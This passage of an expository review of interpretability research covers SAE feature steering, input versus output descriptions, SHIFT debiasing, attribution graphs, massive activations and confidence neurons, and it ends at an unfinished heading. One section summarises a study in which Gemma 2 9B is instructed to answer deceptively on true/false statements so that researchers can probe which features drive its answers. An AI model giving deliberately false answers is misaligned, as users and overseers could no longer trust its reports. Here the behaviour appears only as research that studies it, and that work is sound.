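Arad and colleagues did study individual features. They argued that SAEs had steered badly in AxBench because many of the features mainly detect something in the input and do little to the output. To separate the two roles, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, then compute two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens, one from each of up to 100 texts, that appear in the list.
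- The output score measures how far amplifying the feature raises the probability of a listed token. The prompt is "In my experience," and the amplification is ten times the activation of the strongest feature on that prompt. The score uses the highest-ranked listed token and multiplies its probability by a factor that falls with its rank.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

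Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of each model and close to zero in the last third, while output scores showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

This doesn't mean that features with clear input descriptions are bad at steering. The input score is high only if a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. A feature that activates on "San" and promotes "Francisco" has an input score of 0, although both its input and its output are easy to describe. Features in late layers help choose the next token, which usually differs from the current one, so we should expect them to have low input scores.

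The output score helps predict how well a feature steers the model. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while keeping the same number of random features made no significant difference. Counting listed tokens is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. AxBench is a more independent test, since it uses the feature's written description and also rates fluency and relevance. Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the AxBench score in Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are increases of 86% and 21% over the unfiltered features. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported.

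### When an input description does predict steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a much closer link between what activates a feature and what it does. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users label posts with tags such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they tested how well the feature's activity predicted whether a post had the tag, and kept the 50 best matches. They also removed features with very low output scores.

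On several Stack Exchange forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench. The filter on output scores helped only modestly, so features chosen almost entirely by their inputs steered well. The tags don't fully explain the result, because the chosen features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions.

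This seems to conflict with the AxBench result, where choosing features by detection didn't help. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues needed a feature for each of 500 concepts, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the closest matches. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags also tend to name common topics, which a model can work into an answer more easily than something like "mathematical notation involving angle brackets". A clear input description may therefore predict good steering for common topics but not for features in general.

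Other recent results are also mixed. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents found features that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered reliably. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behaviour doesn't find the best ones for steering. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) found that features that responded to an added pedestrian or stop sign also tended to change braking as expected when amplified. A driving model has few possible actions, so what a feature responds to and what it does may be less likely to differ than in a language model.

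Some of the variation in steering is unrelated to feature descriptions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the number and closeness of neighbouring decoder directions partly predict how much a feature must be amplified to reach a fixed effect, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55. A study that links coherence to steering should therefore check whether the link arises only because coherent features have different neighbours.

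### Describing features by their effects

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to find features like their reputation one, whose effects are easier to describe than their inputs. An explainer model sees which next tokens become more likely when the feature is amplified, and writes a description of the effect. A scoring model then reads text generated with and without the intervention and computes how probable the description is in each case. The score is the average difference in log-probability:

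$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

If the steered text makes the description "words about reputation" five times as probable, it contributes ln 5, or about 1.6.

Paulo and colleagues found that at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, and many features with poor input descriptions had clear effects. Early layers showed little correlation because almost all features had low intervention scores. The researchers adjusted the amplification so that each feature changed the next-token distribution by about the same KL divergence, because a very strong intervention can make any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to produce the same few words every time.

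This negative correlation is between input coherence and output coherence. It can't show that incoherent features are more important, because the method is designed to give every feature an effect of the same size.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on the text that activates a feature with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. To test whether a description matched the feature's effect, they gave a judge three sets of text, one generated while amplifying that feature and two while amplifying random others, and asked which set fitted the description. For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with input-based descriptions and about 56% with descriptions based on promoted tokens. Chance is 33%, so input-based descriptions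 contain some information about effects. Input-based descriptions were also better at predicting what activates the feature, and combining both kinds worked best.

It is useful to describe both what activates a feature and what it promotes. For example, one feature is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, which suggests that it helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for 100 features where both had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one description was more general than the other or the two covered different aspects of the feature.

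The promoted tokens also helped activate features that had no known activating text. Using prompts based on these tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the supposedly dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Steering can show that an amplified feature is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that the unaltered model uses the feature to produce it. Suppose a later neuron switches on only when a feature's activation exceeds 5, and the feature never exceeds 4 on real text. Amplifying the feature to 40 switches the neuron on and may change the output dramatically, but ablating the feature has no effect through that neuron on real text. Steering with neurons has the same problem, so steering can't replace ablations of matched feature pairs.

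*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test for this. The test rescales the steering vector to the size of the difference between the model's activations on a correct prompt and a shuffled one, then checks whether steering still works. Even if it does, the feature may not be necessary, because the model could normally produce the behaviour without it.

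Amplifying a feature may also have effects that its description doesn't suggest. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined features that activated most strongly on disclaimers in which a model states that it is an AI. Steering with these features could instead produce a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. The descriptions fitted the text that activated the features but did not cover all the effects of steering with them.

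They also suppressed three other features to test whether they were necessary. Suppressing any one of them left the model able to do unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers to placeholder text. Steering with each feature separately would not have shown that the model needed at least one of them.

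## Whether the features that drive a task turn out to be interpretable

Researchers can also first rank features by how much each one affects a task, without considering what the features respond to, and then check whether people can describe the highest-ranked ones.

This answers a different question from starting with coherent features, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that an SAE has 10,000 features:

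| | Describable | Not describable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect on the task | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Little or no effect | 3,920 | 5,980 | 9,900 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 100 important features, 80 are describable, but those 80 make up only 2% of the 4,000 describable features. So even if most features in a circuit are interpretable, an interpretable feature may still be unlikely to matter.

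The 80% also has to be compared with the share of all features that are describable. Here that share is 40%, so the important features are describable twice as often as average. If it were 80%, the same result would be no evidence of a link. Studies of this kind therefore have to rate random features too. With that baseline, the two designs must agree on the direction of any link, because if important features are describable more often than average, describable features are also important more often than average.

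### Ratings of features in a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues used this design in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. One of their tasks was verb agreement, in which a model should follow "The teacher" with "has" and "The teachers" with "have". For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verbs would change if the feature's activation on the first phrase ($a_{\text{clean}}$) became its activation on the second ($a_{\text{patch}}$):

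$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\Big|_{\,\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}$$

Here $m$ is the readout and $\alpha$ takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Ordinary attribution patching uses only the gradient at the normal activation. This version, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient at ten points between the two activations, which helps when the output is saturated. In the earlier example, where a feature supplies the right token's entire lead of 6 logits, the ten-point average predicts a fall of about 57 percentage points and the single gradient predicts 1.5. The real fall is almost 50. In practice, Marks and colleagues found that ordinary attribution patching was accurate except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects.

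They then asked people to rate the interpretability of units in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second task in the table is to identify a person's profession from a biography.

| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest estimated effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest estimated effect on identifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

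Important SAE features were more interpretable than random ones, by 10 points on one task and 29 on the other. Important neurons were about as interpretable as random neurons. The "neurons" here include coordinates of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful.

The display shown to raters may have favoured the important features. It included the text that activates each unit and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it. A feature with a large effect probably produces a clearer list of tokens than one with almost none. This can't explain the whole gap between important and random features, since the important neurons had the same advantage and gained little from it. But the researchers also sampled the random features uniformly, without matching them to the important ones on layer, activation frequency or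 activation size, so differences in these could explain some of the gap.

How features are labelled and which ones are annotated also affect the result. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". That could be why the verb-agreement features scored lower than the profession features. In Gemma 2 2B, some features are active almost only on the marker that begins each text. These features can have large effects on the output, but the researchers couldn't interpret them and left them out when annotating the circuits. This removes features from the "large effect, not describable" cell of the table at the start of this section.

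Marks and colleagues also measured how much of the model's performance their circuits account for. They set everything outside a circuit to its mean and scored the result on a scale where 0 is the performance with everything set to its mean and 1 is that of the full model. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance on verb agreement, although some of those nodes stand for the SAEs' reconstruction error. It took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it, though *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons can form small circuits too. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues annotated smaller circuits by hand, and these scored only 0.21 in both Pythia (86 nodes) and Gemma (223 nodes).

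### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

If descriptions of important features are accurate, people should be able to use them to change a model's behaviour in a predictable way. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method they call SHIFT:

1. Train a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can then succeed by detecting gender.
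2. Find the SAE features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's output.
3. Have a person read about each feature and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero, and optionally retrain the classifier on the same biased data.
5. Test it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The researchers judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. In the table, the gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

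| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Circuit features with the largest effect on gender removed | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
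| Neurons with the largest effect on gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

People who had not seen the balanced data chose features about as well as a procedure that used that data to measure each feature's effect on gender, so their descriptions must have captured something about what the features do.

How much the descriptions contributed is harder to judge, because the researchers removed nearly every feature on the list. A random choice of 43 of Gemma's 46 features would have matched about 40 of theirs. The random features in the experiment apparently came from the SAEs as a whole, and most of those would have little to do with biographies. Removing random features from within the circuit would have shown how much the descriptions added beyond selecting features by their effect.

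The task is also an easy one for coherent features, because much of the gender information comes from individual words, and features for individual words are among the easiest to describe. This may also account for the rating of 81.5. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing only the 10 features found in Pythia's embedding, before any layer has processed the text, raised accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, without using an SAE, gave 93.7% with a classifier on the model's first layer. The post presents this as a weakness of the dataset, not of SHIFT.

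### A task with known properties

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that researchers already understood well. In this task, which Munigety also used, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on three properties of the prompt: the name that is the answer, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

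For each value of each property, they computed a supervised feature, meaning one that uses the known labels. The feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

Adding $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Jane}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ to the activation is meant to make the model treat Jane as the answer. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does when given the real activation from a prompt about Jane. The supervised features are a standard for judging SAE features because their meaning is fixed in advance and editing with them works.

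Makelov and colleagues then made the same edits by changing only two SAE features, which they chose in two ways. The first was to pick the features that brought the activation closest to the target, regardless of their meaning. The second was to pick the features that best matched the property, as measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose Mary is the answer in 80 prompts, and a feature is active on 50 prompts, including 40 of those 80. Its precision is 40/50, its recall is 40/80, and its F1 score is 0.62.

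The simplest type of SAE did much worse than the supervised features. Two newer types came close, especially when the researchers chose features without considering what they meant. Choosing features by their interpretation therefore worked fairly well, but it gave less control than the same dictionary allowed. These SAEs were trained on the task's own prompts, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse.

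The same study tests more directly whether importance makes a property interpretable. Removing either the answer name or the repeated name from one attention head's queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the two matter about equally. Yet at the best settings, the SAEs learned a reasonably matching feature (F1 of at least 0.5) for 85% of the answer names and only 10% of the repeated names. The supervised feature vectors for answer names were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the answer-name part of the activations, the SAEs learned more features for repeated names. Training for reconstruction favours the largest components of the activations, even if smaller ones affect the output just as much.

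They found a different problem with the order of the names, a simple two-way property that the same head uses to tell the two names apart. The SAEs split this property into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear theme. A person rating one of these features would probably call it uninterpretable, although together they represent a simple property. Each would also seem unimportant in an average over all prompts, because it is active on only a few of them.

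These results come from one head and one highly regular task, but they show that the choice of SAE can create or hide a link between importance and interpretability.

### Alignment with a concept and effect on the answer

A ranking of features by "causal effect" is only as reliable as the measure used. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when marking factual statements as true or false. They also built a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a statement is actually true. They ranked the 16,384 features of one SAE by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by the average size of the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

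They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

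Ablating the features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's output much more than ablating the features high on both rankings, but it flipped half as many answers. A smaller ablation can't explain the fewer flips, because ablating the probe-aligned features removed more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%).

The features with the largest gradients did no better. The gradient ranking measures only the sensitivity $s_j$ in the estimate $-z_j s_j$ and was almost unrelated to how active the features were, so some features it picked may have been nearly inactive. It also ignores sign, so a set may include features that favour "True" and others that favour "False", whose effects cancel when the researchers remove them together. The most effective set took activation into account, though it may have benefited from containing features with large activations. *Sparse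 Feature Circuits* avoids the first problem because its estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in activation.

Alignment with the truth probe is a narrow kind of coherence, and Tiwari and colleagues didn't describe the features they studied. But their results show how easily a description could be wrong. When they removed the 16 features high on both rankings and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only four changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A researcher who knew only that these features affect answers in a deception experiment might call them deception features, yet removing them didn't make the model more honest. "Promotes the answer True" would fit the results better. The study covers one layer of one model, so the overlap may be different for other tasks.

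### Attribution graphs

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds the features causally responsible for a single output and connects them in a directed graph, called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), both from Anthropic, developed these graphs. The features in both papers come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what MLP layers compute.

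After removing the less influential nodes, Lindsey and colleagues read the texts that activate the remaining features and grouped features with related meanings and roles. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one group of features represented Texas and others promoted the name of a capital. To test the labels, they suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group taken from another prompt, which changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

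The swap is a demanding test of the labels because it uses them to predict a specific new answer. Merely suppressing the Texas group could have made "Austin" less likely even if the features represented something else about the prompt. However, the swap still tests the group as a whole, so one or two well-labelled features could account for most of the effect.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. That estimate is the researchers' own judgement of whole prompts, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of important features are describable. A graph can fail because too many connections are missing, even if its features are clear, and it can succeed when several of its features are obscure.

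### Labels written after the effect is known

People who label features in a circuit usually know which task the features affect. This can help them notice a real pattern, but it can also lead them to see one that isn't there. Suppose that half of the important features and half of the random ones have a real theme. If knowing the task leads people to find a plausible theme for 30% of the important features that lack a real one, they will call 65% of the important features interpretable and only 50% of the random ones. The labelling alone would create this apparent link between importance and interpretability.

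In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the researchers took labelling by role to an extreme by grouping some reconstruction errors according to their position in the circuit. They also acknowledge that feature labels may vary with the annotator and the task. High scores on standard evaluations are not a reliable safeguard either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

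SHIFT and the Texas experiment offer some protection against wrong labels because both use the labels to make predictions that could have failed. A wrong label can still pass if the prediction is too easy to satisfy. For example, if a feature was chosen for its effect on a task, the prediction that removing it will affect the task holds whatever its label is.

Makelov and colleagues limited hindsight in another way. They defined a set of possible meanings in advance, then scored each feature against them. But the set included combinations of properties and groups of names, and they gave each feature whichever meaning fitted best. With enough options, some will fit fairly well by chance. A high F1 score would therefore be stronger evidence if the chosen meaning also fitted the feature on prompts not used to choose it.

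## Important components that no concept describes

Marks and colleagues found some features they couldn't interpret that can still have large effects. Researchers have studied several such components in detail, and some have a clear function that isn't tied to any topic.

A unit can be described semantically, by something its inputs or outputs share, such as Arabic script or words about cold. It can also be described functionally, by its effect on the computation, such as making the model less confident whatever the text is about. Semantic descriptions mostly get higher scores on the usual interpretability tests, which check only what activates a unit.

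### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. An activation counts as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, the median magnitude is 0.2, and a text contains at most four massive activations. These occupy two fixed coordinates of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in an early layer and hardly change until the last few layers.

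The researchers changed these four numbers at the layer where they first appear:

| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Random guessing would score about 40% on these benchmarks. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

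This is a real version of the neuron that outputs 5 on every input. The model depends on these numbers being large, but their exact values carry almost no information about the text.

#### The weights that produce them

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced massive activations to individual weights. A neuron in an early MLP layer takes a large value, and one unusually large weight multiplies that value and adds the result to a single coordinate of the residual stream. In Llama-7B, setting this weight to zero lowered mean benchmark accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211, an increase in loss of about 5.4 nats. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

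The massive activation explains only part of the weight's importance. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, accuracy rose to 50.1%, recovering a little over 40% of the loss. The weight feeds the same coordinate at every token, so some of the remaining damage probably comes from the other tokens.

Removing the weight also made common words and punctuation more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weight suppresses such words. But a model that can no longer use the context may predict common words whatever caused the damage, so suppressing them may not be the weight's specific function.

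#### What the model does with a constant

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a more complete account, which runs as follows for the first token:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a particular direction.
2. An early MLP layer strongly amplifies that direction and writes huge values into a few coordinates.
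3. The values persist because later layers only add to the residual stream.
4. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the vector by its length. If the huge values have a length of 2,000 and everything else has a length of 20, the token's own content makes up only 1% of the result. The normalised vector is therefore almost the same in every text.
5. Many attention heads use this constant vector as a default place to put their attention.
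6. A late layer adds values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, so which word comes first hardly matters. The details of step 2 are in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of the MLP layer's input switches the activations on, and argues that part of the earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

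A massive activation therefore has a good functional description, as a fixed reference point for attention. "Active on the first token" is also accurate, but that description alone gives no reason to expect the model to collapse without the activation.

#### How general the effect is

The damage varies greatly between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zero ablation on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. OLMo-2 had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models the ablation would severely damage.

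Studies of critical weights have also had mixed results. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five models collapsed. Removing the two largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that not all models have critical weights. However, they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the activations. The result shows that size alone doesn't identify a critical weight, but those five models may still have critical weights that weren't removed.

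A trained model can also depend on massive activations that a different design wouldn't need. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1 with a largest activation of 3,818, while a version with different normalisation reached 10.0 with a largest activation of only 92. Massive activations are therefore a by-product of one common design and aren't required for language modelling.

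### Neurons that regulate confidence

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that still has them is probably useful.

These neurons write to directions that the unembedding almost ignores. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it barely affect any logit. Writing there still makes the stream longer, and the final normalisation divides by its length. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the stream without the neuron, $n$ the neuron's activation and $\mathbf{w}$ its output weights. If $\mathbf{w}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$ and the unembedding $\mathbf{W}_U$ ignores it, then, up to a constant factor,

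$$\text{logits} = \frac{\mathbf{W}_U(\mathbf{x} + n\mathbf{w})}{\lVert \mathbf{x} + n\mathbf{w} \rVert} \approx \frac{\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{x}}{\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 + n^2\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}}$$

The neuron appears only in the denominator, so it shrinks every logit by the same factor. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the probabilities move closer together.

Suppose $\mathbf{x}$ has length 3 and the neuron adds a vector of length 4. The total length rises to 5, and every logit shrinks to 60% of its value. If the model is choosing between two tokens and one leads by 5 logits, the lead falls to 3 and the leading token's probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. The loss rises by about 0.04 when the leading token is correct and falls by about 2 when the other token is correct. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the leading token is wrong more than about 2% of the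 time.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured how much the loss changed, first normally and then with the normalisation scale frozen at its original value. For 100 random neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six suspected confidence neurons in GPT-2 small, it removed much of the change in loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. These measurements average the absolute change in loss, so they show that the neurons affect the loss but not whether they lower it overall.

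The most detailed example is a neuron that is more active when text repeats. A model can predict repeated text with great confidence, which makes its error large if the repetition stops. The researchers gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 again, and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation almost back to its first-pass level. The neuron thus responds to a signal inside the model that would be hard to describe by listing the texts that activate the neuron.

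They also found neurons that adjust confidence by moving the predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. These neurons act directly on the logits, but on nearly the whole vocabulary at once.

Common measurements can easily miss confidence neurons. The tokens that such a neuron seems to promote are meaningless, because it barely affects the logits directly. Ablating the neuron hardly changes accuracy, because the top token usually stays the same. Its effect does show up in the loss and the KL divergence.

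### Features that are active on much of the text

SAE training favours features that are rarely active, but some features, which researchers call dense, are active on 10–50% of tokens. Most are hard to describe from the text that activates them, and some researchers have tried to train SAEs without them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are artefacts of SAE training. They removed the directions of one SAE's dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features, but one trained after they removed an equal number of other directions still learned many. Dense features therefore reflect something in the model's own activations, though this test doesn't show that the model uses it.

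Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which together cover both ends of a single line. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several kinds of dense feature, including these:

- Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. They made up 20% of the dense features near the end of the model.
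- Some lie largely in the directions that the unembedding almost ignores, and these made up 40% of the dense features at the same layer. Ablating some of them changed the entropy of the predictions much more than ablating random features did. For the pair they examined, the effect shrank when the normalisation scale was frozen, which suggests the same mechanism as in confidence neurons. Others had almost no effect on entropy.
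- Some seem to track whichever subject is under discussion. In one text, a pair of features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

The last kind is especially hard to describe automatically, because automated description relies on finding one theme across many texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested these features by steering with them and asking a language model which feature of the pair the new text matched. For the pairs that steered best, the judging model found 2–5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. These features may therefore act as temporary labels whose meaning depends on the text, although the researchers can't rule out that each has a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise.

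They explained fewer than half of the dense features and suggest that some of the others may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. They didn't measure how much removing each kind raises the loss, so the average importance of dense features remains largely unknown.

### Features for an operation

The July 2026 study *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* looked for features that support an operation, such as copying, regardless of the words involved. It used Gemma 2 2B and four tasks in which the prompt itself shows the model what to do:

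- Sequence copying repeats a string of random words, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- Word labelling assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model has to label a new list.
- Rule completion uses invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- Translation gives a few word pairs and asks for another.

For each task, the researchers selected features that were active at the last token of at least 90% of prompts, with a similar requirement across groups of prompts that shared a template or set of examples. This left 4 to 78 features out of about 65,000 in each SAE. They removed each set, kept the reconstruction error, and measured accuracy on prompts that the model had answered correctly. As controls, they removed 20 equally large sets of other features with similar activation frequency and average size. The table gives accuracy without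 the selected features, with the average for the controls in brackets, and has a column for each of three types of SAE.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rule completion | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

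Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and always by more than in the controls. This comparison is stronger than most because it controls for both frequency and size. The controls may still have been active somewhat less consistently, since a feature as consistent as the selected ones would probably have been selected too. The selected features may also point in more similar directions, which would make them add up to a longer vector, and matching features individually doesn't control for that. Neither difference seems likely to explain a fall to 18% when the controls stay above 90%.

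#### One feature's effect in different contexts

The study then removed each selected feature on its own in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. There were 239 features across the tasks and SAEs, counting a feature once for each task that selected it. Only three changed the logits in a consistent direction, another three had effects confined to a few directions, and 74 had diffuse effects. The remaining 159 fitted none of the patterns the method tests for, so the evidence for diffuse effects comes from a minority of the features.

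We should expect a feature that supports copying to have inconsistent effects, because it has to help promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If it raises the correct token's logit by 2 in each of 100 prompts with different answers, and changes nothing else, its average effect on each of those tokens across the prompts is only 0.02. A method that looks for a fixed set of promoted tokens would find nothing, even though the feature promotes the correct token in every prompt.

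The study also examined features that help the model recall which country a city is in, and these were only somewhat more consistent. Among those with enough data, 14% to 36% had effects with some simple structure, depending on the SAE, but at most 1.2% had a single consistent direction. A feature can therefore be about a clear concept without always promoting the same tokens.

The researchers chose the task features for being active across many prompts, not for lacking a semantic description, and they didn't score descriptions of these features. The experiment shows that features active across very different words can matter a great deal to a task, but it doesn't show that they matter more than features with clear topics.

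### Are these cases exceptions?

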